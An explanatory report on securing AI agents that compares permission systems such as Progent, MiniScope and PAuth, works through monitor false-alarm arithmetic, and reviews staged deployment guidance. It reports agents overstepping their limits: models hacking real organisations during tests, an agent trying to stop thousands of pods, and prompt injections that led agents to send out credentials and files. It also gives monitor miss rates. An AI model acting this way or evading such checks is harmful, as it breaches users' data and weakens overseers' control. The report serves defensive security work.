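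On AgentDojo, the researchers also wrote a general rule that always allowed harmless read-only tools, so the policies weren't entirely automatic. Progent's default error message encourages the agent to try other tools or arguments, which suits an assistant with several legitimate ways to finish a task. In the shop, instructing the agent to pass the ticket to an employee would be safer.

### MiniScope and AgenTRIM

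*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) chooses permissions with a standard optimisation method instead of a language model. The permissions are OAuth scopes, which services such as Gmail already define for outside programs. MiniScope treats a scope that covers more tools as more sensitive. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope lists the tools in it and finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers them all. It then asks the user to grant any missing scopes, much as a phone asks whether an app may use the camera. It also keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and checks every call.

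A task doesn't always have a single smallest set of permissions. Suppose an assistant needs Alice's address and could find it by reading either the contacts list or old emails. Neither permission includes the other, so someone has to decide which is more sensitive. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope uses its cost formula to make this choice and that its paper doesn't discuss whether the answer is unique.

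Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. When asked to find the smallest permissions for these requests, commercial language models succeeded 70% to 83% of the time and open-source models 20% to 34%. The evaluation measured permission size, delay and user effort, but not the share of attacks that succeed. MiniScope guarantees that every call falls within a permission the user has granted, but if the user has granted permission to send email, an attacker can still use it to send the wrong email.

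*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that audits an agent's tools before the agent starts work, then shows it only the tools it needs at each step, much like causal gating. The paper treats too few permissions as a fault, as well as too many, because an agent without the right tool fails its task.

### PAuth

PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, checks the arguments of each call against the user's own words. In the main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000:

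1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at each bank translates the task into simple code. Ordinary software then extracts the one call that the bank should expect, with the conditions for it. The paper calls this a slice. Chase expects a transfer to Citi of *balance ÷ 4*, provided that *balance > 1,000*.
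3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records the number and the call that produced it.
4. The agent requests a $300 transfer from Chase and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides it by 4 and makes the payment.

If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user to approve that exact payment. An ordinary OAuth permission would allow transfers of any amount to anyone.

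Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthBench, from AgentDojo's tasks and a set of shopping tasks they added. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, rather than trying to trick it, and made 634 calls that changed an amount or recipient, used an irrelevant tool or skipped a condition. Ordinary OAuth permissions let through every call that only changed the arguments. PAuth stopped all 634 calls by having the server ask the user for approval, so it would not protect someone who approves every request.

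PAuth let 71 of 100 legitimate tasks run without asking the user anything. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to another document. In one, the user asked the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack using details in a message from Bob. After the researchers rewrote the 29 tasks to include the missing details, such as the colleague's email address and Slack channels, all 100 ran without interruption.

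Every server involved has to pay between $0.002 and $0.038 per task for the translation. Each service also has to install PAuth or rely on a proxy that does the checking. The servers receive the whole text of the task, so a bank could read instructions that concern other companies.

### When the task itself cannot be trusted

Progent's first policy is only as trustworthy as the user's request, which Shi and colleagues assume is honest. The shop can't assume this, because its agent gets its tasks from strangers. A customer might write that the kettle belonged to a company order and ask for refunds on eleven other orders as well. A policy derived from that ticket would allow all twelve refunds. Progent's tests don't cover this case, because the attackers in them control only what the tools return.

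Asking the user for approval would not help either, because the user is the customer who wants the money. The shop's handwritten policy is safer because it depends on which account opened the ticket, and the customer's wording can't change that.

A personal assistant has a more trustworthy user, but an honest request can still include hostile text, such as when the user pastes in a web page or asks the agent to follow instructions in a document. Zhu and colleagues trust the user's instructions but not everything in the prompt. However, MiniScope calculates permissions from the agent's plan. If hidden instructions have added a step to the plan, MiniScope will find the smallest set of permissions that includes what the added step needs. The user then has to notice that the permission request is suspicious. If she has already granted that permission, she won't see a request.

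PAuth has a similar weak point when it fills in missing details. Suppose the user asks the agent to email the third address in a contacts file. The agent can look up the address and show her a rewritten task with the address highlighted. If an attacker has changed the file, she must recognise that the address is wrong before she signs. Sharma and colleagues explicitly assume that she reviews every task carefully.

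Progent's solver would detect an expansion in the same situation, though it can't determine whether the expansion is legitimate. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on the policy updates, including an instruction to permit every tool. These raised the success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval. This is encouraging, but other attackers may find more effective wordings.

A stricter approach fixes the policy before the agent reads any untrusted text. Progent does this if the user turns off updates or refuses every expansion. PAuth fixes the policy when the user signs the task. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a programming agent that uses a model to predict what the task will require. Software turns that prediction into a maximum set of permissions for the whole task before the agent can see any code or tool output. If the agent later passes work to a sub-agent,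 the sub-agent can receive only permissions from that set.

An early policy limits the agent on tasks that depend on what it finds. For example, the agent would have to stop after reading Alice's email. In the AgentSandbox experiments, agents that chose their tools in advance also completed fewer ordinary tasks. Some of that loss probably came from bad choices, which a better model would make less often. The shop would lose very little, because its agent needs the same three functions for almost every ticket.

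### Elastic least privilege

The systems above refuse a call after the agent has chosen it. Parkinson and colleagues propose also showing the agent the downside of each permission, so that it can choose a plan that needs less access. They have not yet tested this in experiments and provide only an illustrative simulation.

The agent has a small *baseline* of permissions all the time. It can borrow more within an *envelope* that its owner sets, but each loan expires. A *ceiling* forbids certain combinations altogether. One is the combination of all three properties in Meta's Agents Rule of Two. Borrowed permissions use up a budget at this rate per minute:

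cost = s · Σ hᵢwᵢ

Here *wᵢ* is the power of each borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *hᵢ* starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps asking for more. The multiplier *s* depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

If the session has one of the three dangerous properties, φ is 1/3 and *s* is 1.5; if it has two, *s* is 3. The software never lets a session acquire the third, regardless of how much budget is left.

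In the simulation, an agent has to fix a fault in a public code repository. It first borrows permission to read the code for six minutes, at 1.5 units a minute. It then borrows write permission too, which raises the cost to 14 units a minute, and returns both after another six minutes. The total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240 units.

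In another task, a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent reads eight private repositories before the budget runs out, but the ceiling prevents it from publishing anything. The restriction remains after the agent returns its permission to read, because the private code is still in its context.

The budget works like the token bucket for refunds, except that it limits how much permission the agent holds and for how long. It doesn't limit harm directly, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend placing anything irreversible under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

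The ceiling would also block some legitimate work. The support agent has all three properties, so a strict reading of the Rule of Two would forbid every reply. The shop would have to make an exception for sending customers their own data. An attacker could use up the budget to stop the agent from working.

The main uncertainty is whether a model would use the prices well. It might ignore them, or save budget by leaving the task unfinished. Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing agents that see no prices, agents told to prefer lower privileges, agents that see prices but have no budget, and agents with an enforced budget. Until someone runs such a test, the enforced limits are a better reason to adopt the design than the visible prices.

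### What policies cost in lost work and effort

A policy that refuses everything stops every attack, so the number of attacks stopped means little without the cost to honest users:

| System and test | Harmful actions that got through | Legitimate tasks | Effort and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 1.0%, against 39.9% without it | Share completed described as maintained | 6% of policy updates needed approval |
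| PAuth on AuthBench, original wording | None of 634 without the user's approval | 71 of 100 ran without interruption | The user has to answer questions in the other 29 |
| PAuth on AuthBench, detailed wording | None of 634 without the user's approval | 100 of 100 ran without interruption | Someone has to supply the details, and the user has to check them |
| MiniScope on ten applications | Not measured | Not measured | 1% to 7% more delay; simulated users had to confirm 18% to 60% of the time |

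The figures for effort measure different things. Progent's 6% is a share of policy updates, not of tasks, so a task with many updates could still interrupt the user more than once. MiniScope's range comes from simulating three months of Gmail use, and the number depends on the kind of user. PAuth can reduce effort compared with approving every call, because 44 of its 100 tasks needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five. Asking fewer questions also matters for security if people stop reading them when there are too many.

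Progent probably adds more delay than MiniScope because it runs a language model after every tool call to check whether the policy should change. Zhu and colleagues estimate that using a language model to choose permissions would add $0.063 to the cost of each request. Checking a fixed policy costs much less because it only involves comparing a few values.

Simple rules can save time. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) measured several basic protections in a small controlled test. Checking actions against a policy shortened runs by 207.9 seconds because the agent made fewer exploratory calls. A tighter list of allowed tools added 36.4 seconds and eliminated the unsafe behaviour it targeted, which had occurred in 40% of runs, but task success fell by 10%. Filtering malicious content out of what the agent read added 3,218.6 seconds, mostly because the agent kept retrying, and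 reduced unsafe behaviour by only 44%.

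## The argument for restricting before monitoring

Limits take work to write, and they block some honest requests. A business could avoid this cost by giving its agent broad access and watching it closely. The argument for setting limits first has four premises:

1. An enforced limit holds whether harm comes from an error, an attack or the agent's own aims.
2. Monitoring misses some harmful acts and detects others too late.
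3. The fewer things an agent can do, the less there is to monitor.
4. Basic limits are cheap.

If these claims are true, a business should set basic limits before it invests in heavier monitoring. This doesn't imply that limits make monitoring unnecessary.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* similarly advises developers to contain an agent through its environment first, and then steer the model's behaviour. It adds that a tight boundary lets people relax their oversight.

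### Limits and the cause of harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It might go further than its user intended while trying to finish the task. It might misjudge what an action affects, for example by treating a shared system as a test system. Hidden instructions might redirect it. It might also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it had not seen this in practice. Developers would probably need a different training method to fix each of these faults, but a database account that can't delete records prevents deletion in all four cases.

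In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's defences by tricking an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Most of the prompt looked like routine work, but it also told the agent to send login details to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Keeping the login details out of the agent's reach, or blocking the outgoing connection, would have stopped the leak regardless of who gave the instruction.

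A monitor can have some of the same advantage. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a model that checks risky tool calls before they run. The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. But unlike a £50 cap, it still has to judge whether the user agreed to an action, and it can get this wrong.

The case for restricting first depends on the restrictions working. Anthropic found that standard isolation software held up well across its products, while components it built itself failed. For example, researchers reported three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic also warns that more capable models are better at finding unanticipated ways around restrictions. A business should therefore prefer allowlists to lists of forbidden actions, and established database permissions and firewalls to new code.

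### What monitors miss

Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, and it let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified the user as having consented. It also blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 calls from Anthropic's employees.

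Later tests gave somewhat better results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier stopped 89% of dangerous commands in one study. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the classifier with artificial attacks. Anthropic used some of the results to improve it, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test of 128 ambiguous scenarios in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. That figure doesn't predict the miss rate in ordinary use, but it suggests that a monitor is much less accurate on harder cases.

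The claim that monitoring comes too late applies mainly to monitors that examine a call after it runs, such as the security monitoring that took about three days to detect AISI's agents. Even late detection can be useful. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's security team detected the activity independently and, according to ComplexDiscovery, began to contain it before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

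A monitor's misses matter more when each call can do more harm. If an agent attempts ten harmful calls a day and the monitor misses 7% of them, about five will get through each week. The shop could tolerate five bad refunds of £50, but not five calls that copy its customer table.

### The false-alarm calculation

Suppose a large company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it produces:

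true alarms = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alarms = 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

So there are about 1,000 false alarms and 9 or 10 real ones, which means fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If an employee needs five minutes to investigate each alarm, the company has to pay for 84 hours of work every day. Employees who see so few real alarms will probably start to dismiss alarms.

Now suppose the company sets limits that make 95,000 of the calls harmless. Many of them might be order lookups that can return only the current customer's own orders. Only 5,000 calls still need review, and all 10 harmful ones are among them:

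false alarms = 0.01 × 4,990 ≈ 50

About one alarm in six is now real, and investigating them takes five hours a day. The monitor itself hasn't improved.

For this to work, the limits must guarantee that the 95,000 unreviewed calls can't do harm, whatever their arguments and however the agent combines them. The agent must also have no other route to the same systems. A third condition concerns the monitor, which must wrongly flag the remaining calls no more often than it flagged calls overall. The table shows what happens when the assumptions change:

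| Situation | Calls reviewed | False alarms | Harmful calls caught | Harmful calls missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 100,000 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Limits work as described | 5,000 | 50 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Two harmful calls are among the unreviewed ones | 5,000 | 50 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| All the false alarms came from the 5,000 riskier calls | 5,000 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Limits also prevent eight of the harmful calls | 5,000 | 50 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

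If two harmful calls escape review, the company misses nearly five times as many as it did without limits, and reviewing everything would have been safer.

The company may also save less work than it expects, because a monitor might never flag simple lookups. If all 1,000 false alarms came from the riskier calls, reviewing only those calls would not eliminate any of them. The company should check which calls trigger false alarms before it counts on saving work.

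Preventing harmful calls is better than making them easier to find. In the last row, only one alarm in 27 is real, but a harmful call gets past the monitor once every ten days instead of once every two days.

Claude Code already exempts some calls from classifier review, such as reading files and editing files inside the user's project. According to Machine Heart, many of the risky changes in the stress test fell into an exempt category, so exempt calls were not necessarily harmless.

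Harmful calls can be this rare in practice. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks before their release, reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that models caused real incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. The models were assigned to carry out simulated cyberattacks, so existing monitors flagged most of their legitimate actions too. A monitor in that setting would raise far more false alarms than the invented monitor.

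Software can check many of these alarms before a person sees them. In a later review of its own tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records, and Claude examined the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The review found the four serious incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

A second check can also dismiss correct flags. The fast first stage of auto mode's classifier wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary calls. A slower second stage cuts this to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that get through rises from 6.6% to 17%. Automated review therefore weakens the third premise, but it still helps to have fewer dangerous calls to find.

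### What basic limits cost

The shop's first limits are cheap because they mostly use features that its database and firewall already have. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, similarly says in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* that an organisation can often build a sandbox from ordinary firewall rules and by separating parts of its network, without buying a special product.

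An agent with a broader job is harder to restrict. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. Its Claude Cowork product, an agent for office work, first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. Any failure when the virtual machine started made the whole product unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine, so that only the code the agent executes still runs there.

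Isolation can reduce the activity that needs monitoring, but it can also make monitoring harder. Business customers complained that their security software couldn't see activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A developer can recover some visibility by recording every call as it crosses the isolation boundary.

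Monitoring isn't always expensive, either. Auto mode's classifier adds a little processing to each call it checks, and Anthropic no longer charges subscribers for that processing. But a company still needs people to investigate alarms and tune the rules. For an agent like the shop's, basic limits are clearly cheaper to start with. For a general assistant, the cheap limits are probably the coarse ones, such as keeping passwords out of its reach and blocking unknown addresses.

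### Observing an agent before limiting it

Nobody can list all of an agent's needs before it starts work, so some practitioners begin by observing. In SC Media, Michelle Drolet, head of the security company Towerwall, recommends first finding out which AI tools a company's employees use and monitoring those tools continuously, then applying least privilege. In her example, an employee connects an unapproved chatbot to the company's shared drive and asks it to organise his files, and the chatbot moves and deletes files across the whole company.

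Drolet is right that a company can't write limits for a tool it doesn't know about. But finding the tool requires an inventory, which is much simpler than judging the tool's behaviour. The shared drive could also be set to reject any program an administrator hasn't approved. This would have stopped the chatbot even if nobody had discovered it.

For a known agent, the objection is much weaker if logging is separated from monitoring. The shop can start logging on the first day, because recording calls doesn't require alarms or staff to investigate them. It can set tight limits the same day and use the log to correct them. If the log shows 40 refused requests for parcel tracking in a week, the developer can consider adding a tracking function. In the meantime, some customers will have to wait for an employee.

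Hollis also recommends a sandbox trial, which can reduce that delay by revealing some of these needs before the agent goes live. Log-only mode can reveal others later.

The guidance by Rittenhouse of AWS and Johnson of SANS might seem to favour observation. It advises companies to set up data collection on their highest-risk agents first, and to gather at least 30 days of baseline data before tuning detection rules. Agents behave differently from human users, so rules designed for people can flag normal agent activity as an attack.

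Help Net Security points out that the highest-risk agents keep running during those 30 days. At ten harmful calls a day, they would make 300 before anyone had tuned the rules. Some of those calls might also enter the baseline as normal behaviour.

However, the advice concerns detection rules, not permissions. The same guidance describes refusing tool calls by default as the most critical design pattern for agent security, and such a rule works from the first day. Setting the main limits before collecting the baseline can also save work. If the company collects the baseline while the agent has broad access and then removes half its tools, the agent's normal behaviour will change and the company may have to collect a new one.

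### Approval fatigue

Limits could backfire if people respond by approving every request or granting broad access. Claude Code's users appear to do both. The product originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran most commands. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%.

Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. They may read plans more carefully than individual commands, or the plans may need correcting more often.

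To test people's attention to permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

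These figures come from Anthropic, the vendor, which used them to justify making auto mode the default. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own code. Still, people would have to be several times more attentive in real work to match the classifier.

Many users also turn off some or all of the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission request. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

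These figures are stronger evidence against constant approval than against limits. A permission request relies on a person to monitor the agent, whereas a sandbox enforces a boundary without asking anyone. Commands that stay inside the boundary don't need approval, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. The figure measures interruptions, so it doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented.

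People may still switch off a boundary that is too tight. The developer should make it wide enough for ordinary work and decide who may change it. For Cowork, whose users often can't judge a technical command, Anthropic recommends that administrators set an always-on boundary. In the shop, a manager could raise the £50 limit after reviewing the refused refunds, but the employees who handle those refunds shouldn't be able to remove it.

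### Keeping a person involved

MeriTalk (2026) reports that two US officials disagreed about human review at a conference in October 2026. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to restrict agents' privileges, monitor the agents continuously and have them report back to employees. IMDA also considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale.

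The numbers support Rojas if "in the loop" means approving every call. At 30 seconds per call, reviewing 100,000 calls a day would take 104 employees working eight-hour days. If limits cut the total to 5,000 calls a day, about five employees could review them, but each would have to judge nearly a thousand calls a day. The results with paid testers suggest that the employees would miss most of the harmful ones.

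Phogat's position is easier to defend if people approve only a few important decisions. Andrew Tannenbaum, a cybersecurity lawyer, told IT Brew that companies should start with low-risk uses and add more human oversight as agents take riskier actions. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems even when auto mode is on.

Automated monitoring may do better than people on routine calls. Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

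### Misuse of permissions the agent needs

An agent can do harm using only the permissions it needs, as when the shop's agent refunds a customer who lies. Limits can't rule this out unless they stop the agent from issuing refunds or require someone to verify every claim.

Anthropic encountered a similar problem with Cowork. The agent has to contact Anthropic's service to work, so its network allowlist included the service's address. Someone outside the company showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent send the user's other files to an attacker through the same service. The firewall let the transfer through, as intended, because the address was on the list. Anthropic concluded that allowing an address also grants access to every function at that address.

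Anthropic fixed this with a narrower limit that lets the agent contact the service only with a credential issued for that session. Monitoring might not have helped because, as Anthropic points out, when hidden instructions lead an agent to misuse a tool, the log may show only a successful, authorised call. A monitor is useful here mainly if it has information that the limit doesn't use, such as the shop's records of returned goods.

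Monitoring can also help by comparing an action with the user's request. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (small units of running software) and to delete others in which training jobs were using hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. An engineer who manages such a system may need permission to stop any of these jobs, so removing the permission wasn't an obvious solution. A quota might have limited the damage, but someone would have had to set it high enough for legitimate maintenance.

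A business can remove surplus permissions before it has any monitoring, but if an agent needs a permission that could cause serious, irreversible harm, the business should have a blocking monitor or human approval ready when it grants that permission. IMDA similarly prefers limits based on fixed rules and advises adding monitoring or human review where limits are less reliable.

### Limits that nobody knew were missing

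A limit can also be missing when everyone believes it is in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes simulated hacking exercises in an environment built by Irregular. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

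Neither company knew about the open connection until July 2026. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face that month prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own stored test runs, and the earliest incidents it found dated from April. The search missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator.

Other companies had the same problem. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's incident to a configuration error, like Anthropic's. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. Irregular says its investigation found that one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed involved several Irregular customers.

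According to Willison (2026), Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test Irregular ran in May. Irregular has said the incidents reported by early August involved no "sandbox escape", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

Anthropic had logs of these runs for months, but nobody had examined them closely enough to notice the problem. The company says that real-time monitoring and checking every internet connection before the tests began would both have helped reveal it sooner. It also believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation was the right limit for these tests, but a business that relies on limits before it has much monitoring needs to verify that they are in place.

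IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions to confirm that the restrictions work. Before a hacking exercise, a script could try to reach an outside address from every machine and cancel the exercise if any attempt succeeds. The shop could run a similar script each night with the agent's credentials. It would try to retrieve another customer's order, refund £51 on a dummy order and connect to an unlisted address. All three attempts should fail. If any succeeds, the script should switch the agent off and alert the developer.

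This check produces very few false alarms, because a success always means something is wrong. Live monitoring can use the same rule. If a machine should have no internet access, any outgoing connection is a reason to stop the test, and software doesn't have to classify the connection as malicious or harmless. Irregular says that some tests need some internet access to be realistic. The rule is harder to apply to those tests, and the monitor needs a list of permitted addresses.

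Checks need to be repeated because systems change. In one of Irregular's exercises, the name of an invented company matched a real website that the initial review had missed. Irregular now plans to repeat such reviews continuously, since people keep registering new websites. The shop should rerun its script whenever someone changes the agent's tools, accounts or network rules.

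## How staged deployment programmes order the safeguards

The shop's developer now has a set of limits and a script that checks them, but still has to decide when the agent may issue its first refund and how quickly to raise the limits. Government agencies and companies mostly advise introducing agents in stages. Their programmes differ in what has to be ready before launch, what they add as access widens, and what evidence must be in place before the next stage. Few explicitly introduce limits before monitoring.

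### Before launch

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies comes close to putting limits on permissions and call rates before monitoring. An appendix makes both rate limiting and least privilege prerequisites. It advises organisations to limit each permission to the exact resources, operations and period that the work needs, and to use credentials that expire when the job is complete. The main text recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases. Most of the monitoring advice, a list of fourteen recommendations, comes in a later chapter on operating agents.

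The conclusion lists "rigorous monitoring" and human oversight among the "essential prerequisites". According to the chapter on design, developers should also build in live monitoring and a way to interrupt a task. Both passages suggest that monitoring should be in place at launch, though one could read the staged approach as restricting the agent, launching it with little access and then starting to monitor it.

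The conclusion is probably a better guide to what the agencies meant than the order of the chapters. The chapters follow the life of a system, and a team can monitor an agent's live behaviour only after launch, so their order doesn't show when to build the monitoring tools. A team that started building them after launch would be unable to monitor the agent for the first few weeks. The agencies don't define "rigorous", and for an agent that only drafts replies, having an employee read every draft may be enough. The guidance supports having limits in place before launch, but it doesn't support launching without any monitoring.

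IMDA sets out a clearer sequence in its framework for Singapore. A company first decides whether the task suits an agent and, if so, limits the agent's tools, its autonomy and the systems it can affect. During development, it builds technical controls, including rate limits. It then tests the agent, releases it gradually and monitors it continuously. If monitoring reveals an anomaly, the company should go back to reassess the risk and tighten the limits if necessary.

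Microsoft states a different order. In an abstract on the SANS Institute's website for a session that Microsoft sponsored, the speakers advise companies to govern the data an agent can reach before what it generates. This advice puts data permissions before output filters, but not before monitoring. The abstract includes detecting and responding to threats while agents run among six foundations that companies should build in "from day one".

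### GovTech's first phase

GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, provides the clearest example of restricting first. It introduced the programming agents Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. According to IMDA, GovTech first tested for common failures and attacks, then limited the first phase to its own employees and to systems that had less access to data and weren't critical infrastructure. In that phase, GovTech also banned the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools.

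During that phase GovTech began to build central logging and monitoring. It also tried out a way for developers to connect to approved MCP servers from a sandbox, and had testers attack the new safeguards. The second phase opens the agents to developers in other agencies, then to outside contractors. GovTech is reintroducing MCP one service at a time, starting with the design tool Figma, and its own developers get each service first.

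Even here, the order isn't strict. IMDA says GovTech was monitoring risks during the first phase, so the central system probably extended a simpler one. The agents also kept their built-in abilities, including carrying out multi-step tasks on a developer's machine. GovTech mainly postponed outside connections, which are easy to switch off as a group.

Some restrictions were too awkward to keep. GovTech dropped a requirement for complex containers on each developer's machine and let users choose sandboxes in which agents can run some commands without asking for approval each time.

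### Dayos and MSD

Dayos limited the work its agent could do rather than the people who could use it. Before launch, it scored every type of IT ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
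| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Resolves the ticket once the requester confirms | A reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix | An engineer approves the fix before it runs |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | Nothing | People do the work |

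Out of 1,000 tickets, the agent closes 600 without an engineer, prepares 300 for an engineer and leaves 100 alone. Dayos set these permissions before launch and matched the amount of checking to each tier. Dayos says it will reconsider some Tier 3 actions as safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection improve and are proven in real environments, so widening the agent's access depends on better monitoring.

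The tiers depend on sound judgements, and Dayos's judgement that access requests are fully reversible looks doubtful. An administrator can withdraw access, but that doesn't undo the disclosure if someone has already read a confidential file. Asking the requester to confirm doesn't help much either, because a person who asks for a reset of a colleague's password will also confirm it. IMDA doesn't mention identity checks or give an error rate in its account.

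MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, seems to add some of its safeguards in the opposite order. It sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as their permissions, the data they can see and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's system architects, with testing where appropriate. For the highest levels, MSD wants technical measures "beyond monitoring". It is building software into its AI gateway to enforce policies while agents run, and it won't enable higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place.

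This suggests that MSD's less autonomous agents already run with monitoring but without the enforcement software. They still have limits, because the scope of an agent's permissions helps determine its level, and MSD by default confines outside vendors' agents to those vendors' own products. The company appears to have set coarse limits first, then added monitoring, and only then begun to build finer controls for agents with more freedom.

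Many companies will probably start with coarse limits and add a policy engine later, because the engine takes longer to build. This is reasonable as long as the early agents can't do much harm, but a shop that lets an agent issue refunds needs its £50 limit in place before the first one.

### Stages in the SANS and AWS guidance

The guidance by Rittenhouse of AWS and Johnson of SANS describes four stages, from basic chat agents to groups of agents that delegate work to each other and coordinate across organisations. According to AWS's *Agentic security*, each stage inherits every security requirement of the stages before it. A company therefore can't remove a permission limit just because it has bought a better monitor.

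The first stage already needs data limits, because prompt injection works even on an agent with no tools or autonomy, as Help Net Security points out.

Rittenhouse and Johnson also propose measuring attack surface minutes, the time a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. A company can use this measure to decide when it must replace periodic scans with continuous monitoring, or when software must contain a problem without waiting for a person. The measure resembles the response time *D* in the exposure formula but leaves out *h*, the harm that one call can do, so a weakness that stays exploitable for an hour counts the same in a read-only agent as in one that pays refunds.

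The paper recommends several measures to shorten those minutes. When an agent crosses a threshold, a circuit breaker suspends it immediately. The company's software then simultaneously revokes credentials, blocks outgoing connections, disables tools and restricts data. Most of this response removes permissions, so it works best if the agent has its own credentials.

Other AWS material is less helpful as a schedule. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* defines five levels of maturity:

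| Level | Permissions | Call limits | Monitoring and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents can use every available tool | None described | High-risk actions run without review |
| 2 | Each agent has its own identity and limited permissions | Time and memory limits on each tool call | Reviewers maintain a shared list of tools |
| 3 | A central gateway handles authorisation | As before | Every tool has a version and a date when its review expires |
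| 4 | The gateway refuses calls by default | Rate limits at the gateway and the tools | Alarms for failed authorisation, and human approval of high-risk changes |
| 5 | Policies adapt to observed behaviour | As before | Automated tests look for changes, and software removes expired tools |

Limited permissions come two levels before alarms, but rate limits come at the same level as alarms. If the shop used the levels as a launch plan, it would issue refunds at level 2 with no cap on their number. AWS doesn't recommend this, and warns against treating rate limits purely as a way to control costs, because a runaway loop can then affect other systems before anyone responds.

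*Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) summarises a separate AWS scheme that sorts agents into four scopes by how much they can do and decide. The first scope covers only read-only work that a person starts and that follows a fixed path, so it would be a sensible place to begin.

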